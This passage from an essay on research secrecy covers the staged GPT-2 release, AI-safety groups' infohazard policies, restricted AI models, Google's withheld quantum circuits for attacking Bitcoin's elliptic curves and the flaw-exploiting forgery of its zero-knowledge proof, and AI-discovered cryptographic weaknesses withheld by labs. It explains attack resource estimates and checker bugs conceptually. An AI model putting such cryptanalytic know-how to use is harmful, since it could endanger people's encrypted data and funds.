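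The delay gave outside partners time to study misuse, just as coordinated disclosure gives companies time to fix a flaw. Here the only fix was better detection. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of text from the full model, but OpenAI said this was not accurate enough for the detector to be used alone.

OpenAI had published the method behind GPT-2, so other people could train their own version. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had done so and would release his version. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, mainly to support the idea that researchers could agree to hold something back. His copy also turned out to be weaker than the original. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released a replica of the full-sized model. They estimated that training it took about $50,000 of computing, and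 argued that anyone with that much money could have done the same.

The full model was therefore not publicly available for about six months. When OpenAI released the original in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Critics could conclude that the danger had never existed, while supporters could conclude that waiting had done little harm.

### Conjecture's rules

Leahy later co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published in July 2022, divides projects into three levels. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, only named groups may know about a private one, and anyone may know about a public one. The company's reason for limiting the numbers was that if each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is only 21%. By the same calculation, the chance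 for five people is 77%.

Conjecture's policy covered anything that might speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. It applied even to the company's interest in an already published technique, which is an attention hazard in Bostrom's terms. It did not cover information that would merely embarrass the company. The Atomic Energy Commission had no such limit in 1947, when officials classified medical reports to avoid lawsuits. If asked directly, Conjecture's staff were supposed to admit that they were keeping secrets and explain why.

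Conjecture made secrecy much easier to impose than to lift. Anyone could ask to make a project secret, and Leahy, who coordinated the system, would normally agree. Publishing a private project required the consent of every member and of a strong majority of trusted outsiders. The outsiders Conjecture was considering, including Yudkowsky, were prominent alignment researchers who could catch a careless release but were less likely to challenge the belief that such secrecy was necessary.

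Leahy would also decide whether a leak was intentional, in which case the leaker would be dismissed. If Leahy was the suspect, a colleague would decide. Conjecture published the policy partly so that others could hold it to its promises. Outsiders could criticise the rules but could not see how the company applied them.

### Three readings of the atomic precedent

Three years before it closed its research to the public, MIRI published Katja Grace's 72-page study of Szilard. MIRI wanted to know whether he had, as people claimed, foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced its risk. According to MIRI's summary, Grace found that he correctly made several important predictions and that his secrecy efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation". She added that the delay may not have mattered, since Germany was far behind for other reasons. She also found that his and Einstein's approach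 to President Roosevelt led to a committee, but that the committee apparently did not cause the later acceleration of the American programme.

These conclusions are cautious and do not make Szilard a clear success, but the summary largely omits Breit's committee. Szilard is also a selective choice of subject, because he is famous for having been right. A fair test of early warnings would include scientists who raised alarms about technologies that turned out to be harmless.

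In 2022, Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, reviewed the whole bomb programme and warned readers not to treat it as a guide to AI. He noted that AI is not itself a weapon and that companies may develop it in peacetime. He also gave examples of secrecy that backfired. For instance, the first release of the Smyth Report mentioned a reactor problem caused by xenon, and officials deleted the sentence from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

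Later findings by Park and colleagues contradict Ord's claim that the Germans never discovered their mistake about graphite. Ord's section on secrecy is mostly about rival countries and does not discuss what secrecy kept from Congress or from the workers at Oak Ridge, so it makes secrecy look less harmful than it was.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the comparison with fission most forcefully in Situational Awareness, published in June 2024. His chapter on security opens with the 1939 meeting at which Szilard's group failed to persuade Bohr of the need for secrecy. Aschenbrenner argued that American AI companies were about to repeat the mistake by letting China steal their work. He wanted them to protect model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a finished model, and algorithmic secrets, the technical discoveries that make training more efficient. He thought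 these secrets could be worth as much as having ten to a hundred times more computing power.

He proposed government vetting and constant monitoring of staff, and data centres with no connection to outside networks. Such rules might slow each company, but he thought it better for the United States to keep 90% of its speed than to lose its whole lead to theft. He thought companies could keep the secrets, because perhaps only dozens of people needed the details of any one discovery. Trading firms already protect strategies that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

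Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence was Fermi's unpublished graphite measurement. He wrote that Germany's resulting choice of heavy water "ultimately doomed" its bomb project. That claim is much stronger than the evidence allows, because the German army still rejected graphite after learning of the boron impurities. Ord also notes that Soviet physicists correctly worked out graphite's value as a moderator and published it in the *Physical Review* in 1940, apparently without the Germans noticing. Germany could therefore have learned of graphite's value despite the silence at Columbia.

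Aschenbrenner also applied Szilard's example to a different kind of secrecy. Szilard had asked scientists to hold back papers, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted security that only a government could enforce. The Manhattan Project is a better precedent, though its security officers caught no spies at Los Alamos. Whether or not Fermi's silence mattered, a thief who copies a model's weights gets a working model, so Aschenbrenner's case for protecting them does not depend on this history.

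### The charge of insularity

Critics of secrecy in AI safety say that it leaves a small group to judge its own work. Outsiders had struggled to assess MIRI even when it published freely. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who evaluated charities at GiveWell, complained that the organisation made enormous claims but had few impressive endorsements. After 2018, donors could not read most of the research they were paying for. Despite the secrecy, MIRI's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that Karnofsky had helped to found, gave it $4.38 million in 2020.

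Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that the organisation became very secretive in 2017, when its leaders came to expect powerful AI sooner. (CFAR, a related organisation, ran rationality workshops.) By her account, MIRI told researchers not to ask one another about their work, because the answer might reveal that a secret project existed. They were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could introduce people with similar projects.

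Her account is hard to reconcile with MIRI's claim that secrecy let researchers share ideas freely with colleagues. Both may be true if people talked openly within a project but not between projects. In that case, MIRI had reproduced some of the compartmentalisation that Groves imposed, and an executive had to notice connections that researchers might otherwise have found by talking to each other.

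Taylor also said that people discouraged her from writing a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive, because a serious discussion could make it arrive sooner. She disagreed with the leadership about the timing, so the rule made it harder to dispute a belief that the secrecy depended on. She thought the secrecy was also hard to criticise, because a critic would have to describe what she was not supposed to discuss.

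MIRI's leadership replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered. Much of the argument that followed was about what caused a mental health crisis she had described. Her follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, responded to the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who blamed the crisis on influences other than MIRI. That dispute does not settle whether researchers could discuss their work with each other. Taylor's account is only one person's and was written four years later, but her colleagues could have contradicted what she said about their instructions.

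Another complaint is that secrecy can hide a lack of results. Outsiders cannot tell whether an organisation that publishes nothing has made dangerous discoveries or no discoveries at all. MIRI has a good answer to any suggestion that it hid a lack of results, because it announced its own failure after two years. But other researchers still could not learn much from the failure. Soares could not say whether the theory was wrong, and outsiders could not help him find out without seeing it.

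Defenders also point out that ordinary companies keep secrets without anyone calling them insular. But a company's customers can test the product, and a trading firm soon learns whether its strategy makes money. The only such test for early theoretical research is criticism by other experts. MIRI acknowledged in 2018 that it would get less criticism, and judged the loss acceptable because outsiders often misunderstood its published work anyway. It may have been right about most readers, but even a few good critics could have found a mistake.

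### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. It also withheld details of most of the flaws the model had found, because nobody had fixed them yet.

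Anthropic was therefore withholding both a model and findings, and findings spread more easily. The company cannot take back a finding once it has told someone, since the description of a software flaw may fit in a paragraph that any reader can keep and repeat. A model is a large file that can stay on the company's computers while customers send it questions, so the company can monitor what they ask, cut them off, and admit more users gradually.

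A competitor who hears about a restricted model still needs expertise and a great deal of computing power to train its own. But the announcement shows that the model's abilities are achievable, as the bombing of Hiroshima did for atomic weapons. Restricting a model keeps it from people who cannot build their own, but announcing it may encourage a well-funded rival to try.

Restricting a model also allows more scrutiny than hiding a finding, because outside users can test it. But Anthropic chose those users, and they gained an advantage over smaller developers who had to wait. Anthropic also published cryptographic fingerprints for some of the unfixed flaws, which are short codes calculated from its reports. When it later releases a report, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that Anthropic had written the same text in April. Before the release, outsiders cannot use the code to check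 that the flaw is real.

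## Google's withheld quantum attack circuits of 2026

A week before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Google published figures for a more efficient quantum attack on the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin, but kept the method secret. It released a cryptographic proof that the method existed and needed no more computing resources than stated. Few attempts at self-censorship have had as quick and clear an outcome. Two months later, a researcher in France published his own method, which worked about as well.

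### Why quantum computers threaten elliptic curves

In elliptic-curve cryptography, everyone starts from the same public point *P* on a curve. A user's private key is a secret number *k*, and the public key is *Q* = *kP*, or *P* added to itself *k* times. Computing *Q* from *k* is quick, but with a 256-bit key, the best known method for recovering *k* from *Q* on an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Anyone who could recover *k* from a Bitcoin owner's public key could take the coins, and no bank could reverse the payment.

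In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a fast method for a quantum computer, which stores information in qubits. Qubits can hold a combination of many values, called a superposition. Shor's algorithm puts all pairs of numbers *u* and *v* into superposition and calculates the point *uP* + *vQ* for each pair. Because *Q* = *kP*, this point equals (*u* + *kv*)*P*, so adding 1 to *v* and subtracting *k* from *u* leaves it unchanged. If *k* is 3, the pairs (8, 1), (5, 2) and (2, 3) all give 11*P*. A final step, the quantum Fourier transform, uses this pattern to produce numbers from which an ordinary computer can calculate *k*.

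No existing machine can carry out this attack on real keys. Even the most efficient designs need more than 800 logical qubits, which are error-corrected qubits each built from hundreds of physical ones. Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* reports that the record in July 2026 was just under 100.

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems chosen to resist quantum computers. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. According to *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026), sensitive US federal systems should switch their digital signatures by 2031, and a NIST draft would forbid the older methods after 2035. Google has set itself a target of 2029. The new systems may have weaknesses of their own. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes an AI-discovered quantum algorithm that attacks the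 mathematics behind some of them, though it is so far too slow to use.

A resource estimate helps people decide how soon to replace their cryptography. It gives the number of logical qubits an attack needs and the number of Toffoli gates, operations that flip one qubit if two others are both 1. These gates require a lot of computing resources, and their number largely determines how long the attack takes. Suppose a company needs six years to replace its cryptography, and expects quantum computers to reach 1,200 logical qubits in five years and 2,400 in eight. The company has two years to spare if an attack needs 2,400 logical qubits, but will finish a year late if it needs only 1,200.

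### One point addition and the full attack

In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) reported two new circuits (sequences of quantum operations) for adding two points on Bitcoin's curve. One needed at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. The other used more qubits to reduce the number of gates, needing at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates.

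The full attack repeats this addition many times. It processes the two 256-bit numbers *u* and *v* in pieces of 16 bits, which takes 2 × 256 / 16 = 32 additions, and known shortcuts remove four of them. Looking up points in a table adds 3 × 2¹⁶ gates to each addition, and the attack needs 16 more qubits. For the first circuit, the total is

28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million Toffoli gates.

Google left some margin and estimated that the full attack would need at most 1,200 qubits and 90 million gates, or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The best earlier design for attacking a single key needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many qubits. Bischoff gives the figures for one addition as the requirements for breaking the encryption, which makes the gate count about thirty times too low.

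Babbush and colleagues estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run the attack. At 15 microseconds per gate, the attack's 70 million gates would take about 18 minutes. An attacker could do half the work before seeing the victim's public key, which leaves about nine minutes. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might break the key and redirect the money while the payment was waiting to be recorded.

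### Google's reasons for secrecy

Members of the team had earlier published their attacks on RSA in full. This time Babbush and colleagues worried that the details might help criminals or hostile states before everyone had switched to quantum-resistant cryptography. They compared withholding the details to coordinated disclosure, in which a flaw that is hard to fix can justify a longer delay. Elliptic curves are very hard to replace in cryptocurrencies. Bitcoin's users have to agree on new software, and then owners have to move their coins. About 1.7 million bitcoins sit in an old type of address with a visible public key, and owners who have lost their private keys can't move them.

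Google withheld the circuits but did not want to hide the estimate, because people who think an attack is difficult may put off switching to quantum-resistant cryptography. But an unsupported figure might look like scaremongering and could by itself damage confidence in a currency. The company discussed the matter with the US government, and *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) urged other research teams to follow its example.

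Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the improvement in 2025, had intended to publish it as usual but met objections, and publishing a proof was a compromise. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) explains that he thought a quantum computer able to break real keys was unlikely to exist within years, but put the chance above 10%. If one did appear that soon, some companies would not have switched in time, and the details might help attackers more than defenders.

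The best argument for the compromise is that defenders had little direct use for the circuits. Programmers can use the details of a software flaw to repair it, but nobody can repair an elliptic curve. A company that believes the estimate can plan its switch to post-quantum cryptography without the circuits.

### What the proof established

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers developed the idea in the 1980s. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, by the security company Trail of Bits, illustrates it with a program that adds two secret numbers. Someone who enters 2 and 3 can prove that the program ran correctly and produced 5, but a reader of the proof cannot tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

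Google wrote a program whose secret input was a circuit. The program worked as follows:

1. It calculated and published a fingerprint of the circuit, like those Anthropic published for its reports of unfixed flaws.
2. It generated 9,024 pairs of points from the circuit's own data, so that Google could not simply choose easy tests.
3. It simulated the circuit on every pair and checked the answers. An ordinary computer can do this because adding two particular points is ordinary arithmetic. Only the full attack needs superposition.
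4. It counted the qubits and Toffoli gates, and stopped with an error if the circuit exceeded the stated limits or gave a wrong answer.

Other software then turned the record of this run into a short proof that the program had finished without an error. Google published the program and the proof so that anyone could check them.

A circuit that gave wrong answers for more than 1% of inputs would have passed all 9,024 tests with probability at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰. Shor's algorithm can tolerate a few errors. Even if each of the 28 additions failed on 1% of inputs, at most 28% of attacks would fail, and the attacker could try again.

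The proof covered only one point addition. Google used standard methods to calculate from it the resources needed for the full attack, and the estimates of physical qubits and running time in minutes depended on assumptions about future hardware. The proof also relied on elliptic curves, so someone with a large enough quantum computer could forge such a proof.

### The forged proof

On 17 April, Trail of Bits published a forged proof that a circuit could add two points with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Such a circuit is impossible, but Google's original software accepted the proof.

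Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits had exploited two bugs in the checking program. Google had switched off some safety checks, presumably to reduce the computation needed for the proof. Ryan could therefore give Toffoli gates an invalid code that made the program carry them out without counting them. The program also failed to check that a gate's two inputs and output were different qubits. Ryan could reset a qubit to zero by using it for all three, which real quantum gates cannot do because they must be reversible. His circuit actually used about six million Toffoli gates and could not have run on a quantum computer.

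Google had corrected the program before Trail of Bits published, and Babbush and colleagues revised their paper on 15 April. The bugs had not affected their figures. But until the correction, checking a proof could not show whether it was forged, so even though readers did not have to take the physicists' word for the result, they were relying on Google's programmers to have written the program correctly.

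Ryan could find the bugs only because Google had published the program with thorough instructions. Outside scrutiny therefore led to corrections in the public part of Google's work in about two weeks, but outsiders could not examine the withheld circuits.

### The circuits from Rennes

On 1 June André Schrottenloher, who works in Rennes for the French research institute Inria, published circuits similar to Google's, along with the code to build and test them. The circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates in the full attack.

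| Circuit | Qubits, one addition | Toffoli gates, one addition | Qubits, full attack | Toffoli gates, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 1,191 | 81 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 1,208 | 72 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 1,441 | 64 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 1,462 | 58 million |

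Adding two points requires a division, which uses more computing resources than any other step. Earlier circuits did this division with a version of Euclid's algorithm, a method for finding common divisors. A quantum circuit cannot simply discard its intermediate results, and storing them takes up qubits. Schrottenloher's circuit runs Euclid's algorithm but keeps only a compact list of the steps. It then replays the list on a second pair of numbers to complete the division.

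He took this idea from a paper that members of Google's team had published on a different quantum algorithm. Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, dates that paper to October 2025 and calculates that the secret lasted 63 days, so Bischoff's "only a few days" is wrong. Gidney admitted the team had known that anyone could work out the method by reading its earlier papers and putting "two and two together". He had found the more efficient attack before the October paper appeared, but keeping it secret would have meant also withholding a multiplication technique with other uses.

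Schrottenloher's rediscovery was only partly independent, since he knew from Google's figures how good a circuit could be. He published everything because earlier researchers had done so, and he declined to discuss Google's arguments for secrecy.

More than a hundred people and their AI agents then entered an open contest to improve the circuits, which Justin Drake, a co-author of Google's paper, helped to organise. The contest scored each circuit by multiplying its qubits by its Toffoli gates, and by 26 July the best score was half of Google's. That exaggerates the improvement, because entrants knew one of the two points in advance and some changed irrelevant parts of their circuits until they drew favourable tests. When Long and colleagues adapted the best circuit for the full attack, it needed 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates, still a score about a third below Google's. *Sub-900-Qubit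 secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) reports an open circuit from October that used 893 qubits for one addition and stayed within Google's limit on gates.

### Gidney's case for publishing

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher the same day and concluded that researchers "should just publish openly". He had not expected the secret to last the year, even without the clue in the earlier paper. Few people work on quantum computing, so he thought that announcing a secret could attract a hundred times as many to the problem, citing the planned contest as an example. Knowing that a solution exists also helps researchers, as Groves had told Congress about the atomic bomb. Finally, criminals and governments can learn from a proof whom to threaten. If quantum computers could already break real keys, Gidney wrote, it would be "idiotic" to announce that you alone knew a much more efficient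 attack.

Open publication would also have drawn attention to the problem and revealed that a solution existed. Gidney's first two reasons therefore show mainly that withholding a method gains little time once its performance is public. Complete silence might have gained more time, but defenders would have kept planning with outdated figures.

Events after June give his conclusion better support. Once a good design was public, other people could improve it, and defenders learned that even Google's estimate had been too high. Google's proof gave the contest's entrants a target but no design, and they built on the method that Schrottenloher had adapted.

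The secrecy probably did little good or harm. It could have prevented an attack only if it had lasted until someone had a machine that could run the circuits, and in 2026 the largest machines had less than a tenth of the logical qubits required. Defenders, meanwhile, had the estimate from the first day and waited only nine weeks for circuits they could examine.

### The comparison with 1940

Aaronson had doubted from the start that the secret would last. He compared Google's secrecy to that of Frisch and Peierls because he wondered whether quantum computing would soon reach the point where researchers should stop publishing. The cryptographers who told him to favour publication added that it might be necessary to frighten people who still used vulnerable systems. Their objection holds because, unlike people threatened by an atomic bomb, those users can protect themselves by switching to post-quantum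 cryptography.

The two cases also differ in what the scientists hid. Frisch and Peierls made a kind of resource estimate when they calculated how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and they kept both the figure and their reasoning from the public. Google published its estimate but hid the method. Researchers in quantum computing therefore knew how good Google's circuits were, whereas nobody had told German physicists that a bomb needed surprisingly little uranium-235.

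A commenter on Aaronson's post recalled a similar case from 2017, in which researchers announced an attack on an ordinary cryptographic system without giving the details and someone else worked it out within a week. By contrast, IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret, and academics took at least 14 years to rediscover it. These cases suggest that announcing a discovery while withholding the details leads others to find it sooner, but the problems differed in difficulty and far fewer people studied cryptography in the 1970s. Google's case can't isolate the effect of the announcement either, because Schrottenloher had the team's earlier paper as well as Google's figures.

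## Cryptographic weaknesses found by AI and withheld in 2026

A human researcher found the quantum attack that Google withheld. Later in 2026, AI models began to find cryptographic weaknesses too. Anthropic published several, but in December both Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found others and would not say which encryption these affected.

### The published attacks

On 28 July Anthropic published two attacks that Claude Mythos had discovered. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Computers use digital signatures to check who sent a message or a software update. HAWK had got fairly far towards becoming a standard, but nobody relied on it yet. Green (2026) explains in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* that the attack roughly halves HAWK's security, measured in bits. If breaking a scheme should take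 2¹²⁸ steps, halving the bits leaves 2⁶⁴. A thousand computers that each carry out a billion steps a second would need about ten billion billion years for 2¹²⁸ steps, but only seven months for 2⁶⁴. Doubling HAWK's key sizes would restore the lost security but reduce its efficiency, which was its main attraction.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, found it especially worrying that the attack needed no new mathematics and only extended tools that specialists already knew. Anthropic's other July result improved an attack on a version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES, with fewer rounds than the full cipher. Like the attack on 31 of Skipjack's 32 rounds, it helps people judge the full cipher's safety margin but does not break it.

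*OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI released more than 700 papers that made progress on 372 open problems in mathematics. The release alarmed some of the world's leading cryptographers, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*. They had good reason to worry, since people trust RSA and elliptic curves, like ciphers, only because experts have failed for decades to break them. The October papers made that evidence less reassuring.

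On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of several post-quantum standards. A lattice is a regular grid of points. Lattice schemes hide a secret in a grid with hundreds of dimensions, where finding the grid point nearest to a given position is very hard. Many practical versions save space with a structured lattice. For example, a 256 by 256 table contains 65,536 numbers, but if each row is a shifted copy of the row above, a computer can store the 256 numbers in the first row and work out the rest.

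Anthropic used an unreleased Claude model to find a quantum algorithm that attacks some structured lattices faster than earlier methods. The algorithm concerns the mathematics behind two NIST standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the first of which already protects messaging apps and cloud services. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who helped to invent zero-knowledge proofs, wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that threatening those systems would take quantum computing resources "of astronomical proportions". She added that the work did not improve the known attacks by ordinary computers on the main lattice schemes.

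Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic showed its results to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing them. According to Faisal, the 21 cryptographers who reviewed the work agreed that it had no practical consequences for today's systems. Readers could therefore compare Anthropic's account with an outside assessment and check the mathematics themselves.

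### Chen's instruction

The same day, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told researchers in an internal message to stop using the company's AI on mathematical or algorithmic problems whose solutions might break cryptography. He warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*. OpenAI did not confirm the report. The instruction apparently barred staff from asking the models cryptography questions or using them for their own open-ended research, but allowed some work to continue on a need-to-know basis.

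Chen compared the danger with two recent flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the web. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI. PHP's developers issued emergency patches on 21 October, and some organisations took their websites offline as attackers tried to exploit the flaws. A weakness in the mathematics of encryption would be harder to deal with, because no patch can repair it.

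Breit's committee let physicists make their measurements and stopped only publication, whereas Chen's instruction was meant to prevent the discovery itself. An undiscovered weakness cannot be leaked, but OpenAI cannot warn anyone about it either. Outsiders can run the models OpenAI has released for download, and someone who finds a weakness that way may post it online. The instruction therefore makes most sense if OpenAI's unreleased models are far ahead of anything others can use.

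### Two warnings on 2 December

On 2 December the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". Their joint statement, on the NSA's website, did not name the companies or the cryptography. The agencies said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

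In a separate notice that day, the NSA described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" and urged operators of classified and military systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two descriptions, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

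The two statements may be compatible. *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the notice as mentioning the discoveries alongside "existing concerns about quantum computing", so the "significant threat" may be both dangers together. The NSA also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A weakness that nobody can exploit for ten years therefore matters a great deal for a military secret that has to last for thirty, though it hardly matters for a card payment made today. The agencies did not explain this, and Tangermann's headline went further than either statement.

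Rumours had been spreading for days. Faisal reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency was investigating claims that someone had broken 2,048-bit RSA, though most experts thought the computation had factored a much smaller number. Bitcoin's price plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official who tried to calm people: "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food."

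### The companies' statement of 5 December

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the government had been referring to their findings, and answered some of the obvious questions.

| Question | What the companies said |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Researchers at each company, separately, while testing unreleased models |
| What kind of weaknesses are they? | Weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, which have always existed |
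| Which algorithms do they affect? | "Some of the cryptography that protects the internet", without naming any |
| How serious are they? | Not an immediate threat to the public |
| When and how did the companies find them? | "In recent months"; they are withholding the exact dates and the methods |
| What do the findings leave unaffected? | NIST's post-quantum standards |
| When will the companies switch their own systems? | In the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier; they had planned to take several years |

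The companies added that the weaknesses were unrelated to the published lattice papers. They had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, notes that nobody had revealed whether the findings weaken some mathematical assumptions or break them completely. The difference can determine whether an attack is practical. A 256-bit elliptic curve should take about 2¹²⁸ steps to break. If a new attack takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, cryptographers may call the curve broken, but a billion computers each doing a billion steps a second would still need 40,000 years. If it takes 2⁷⁰ steps, the same computers would need about 20 minutes. The companies' description of "no immediate threat" could fit either case, if an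 attack that only they know about does not count as an immediate threat.

The statement also does not make clear whether the two companies found the same weakness. If they did, one of them rediscovered it independently, and a third laboratory could soon do the same. The companies offered nothing that outsiders could check, although in April Anthropic had published fingerprints of its reports on unfixed software flaws, and Google had supported its estimate with a zero-knowledge proof.

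### Working from clues

Experts who had not seen the findings tried to guess what they were, and the privacy and security specialist Christopher Soghoian collected their guesses on 4 December in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026). Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's guidance that the hidden discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was broken, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.

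Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said that his company had received a briefing and that the matter was serious. He advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

The guidance is suggestive but far from conclusive. It told operators to remove several methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but accepted 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. It did not say that anyone had broken the listed methods, none of which is currently approved for these systems anyway.

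### Arguments for and against silence

The main argument for withholding the details of a weakness is that replacing old encryption takes years and people can start without them. An executive order from June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2030 or 2031, depending on the use, to convert their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) identifies the old standards and their replacements, so organisations already know what to install.

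Google had made a similar argument for withholding its circuits, but nobody had the quantum computer needed to run them. If Valsorda is right and the new attack is fast enough, criminals could run it on existing machines. Publishing it would then be much more dangerous than publishing Google's circuits.

Secrecy protects people only until someone else finds the weakness. If five other laboratories each have a 1% chance of finding it in any month, the chance that none of them finds it is 74% over six months but only 9% over four years. Anthropic and OpenAI need roughly six months to switch. On these invented figures, secrecy would probably protect the fastest organisations but not those that wait for the government's deadlines.

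Critics object that outsiders cannot rank the risks. A bank that uses both RSA and elliptic curves does not know which to replace first, or whether it can safely wait for a planned upgrade. In its statement of 3 December, NIST told organisations to hurry but named no algorithms. Soghoian fears a rushed migration that costs more than a planned one and knocks important systems offline. Exaggerated rumours make this more likely, and the people who could correct them are staying quiet.

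The announcement also helps rivals work out where to look. The companies said that the weaknesses were mathematical and did not affect the post-quantum standards, which leaves few important candidates apart from RSA, elliptic curves and the original Diffie–Hellman method. A foreign laboratory with strong AI models now has a good reason to use its computing power to search these for weaknesses. Gidney had raised the same problem after Google's announcement. But the government could hardly have persuaded everyone to hurry without giving a reason that revealed something.

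Goldwasser takes a position between the two sides. She supports careful disclosure when people need time to assess a discovery and protect themselves, but opposes slowing the research because she doubts that anyone can contain mathematics within a country or a few laboratories. By her standard, the companies could reasonably withhold the weaknesses for a time, but Chen was wrong to stop researchers from looking for them. She has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products and which her essay mentions. However, cryptographers have long made the same argument for open attempts to break their ciphers, and Anthropic and OpenAI cited her essay in their statement.

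### How voluntary was it?

The companies wrote that they had consulted the government closely "on what to disclose and when". Their statement mentions no legal order to stay silent. The White House promoted it alongside a statement from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who said the companies had promised, in a "historic White House Accord", to act responsibly. Soghoian believes that people briefed on the findings have sworn to keep them secret and could lose access if they speak. The outside reviewers of Skipjack, by contrast, were able to publish their conclusions.

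On 6 December Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI cryptography research at the NSA's request. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) cites two unnamed people who said Anthropic had held back since October and Google since November. If this is right, Chen's instruction was at least partly a response to the government. News outlets disagree about how firm the request was, and *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) makes it sound like an order. Most companies would find even a request from the NSA hard to refuse.

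According to the same Reuters report, the NSA is considering compulsory rules that would require security clearances for researchers doing sensitive code-breaking work in the AI industry and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Commercial users would also face limits on using AI to search for weaknesses. These rules would be much closer to classification than the 1981 review scheme, under which authors could ignore the agency's advice. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry and independent experts have argued such controls would harm national security.

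A first look would also give the NSA a conflict of interest, because the agency breaks foreign codes and might prefer to use a weakness for a while before anyone fixes it. Soghoian asks whether it already knew about these weaknesses. There is no public evidence that it did, but if it did, its silence deprived everyone else of years in which they could have switched in an orderly way. The government has a process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws it discovers, but Soghoian thinks the process favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

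NIST says it will soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the old algorithms. If that timetable drops 256-bit elliptic curves well before large RSA keys, outsiders will have better evidence for Valsorda's guess.

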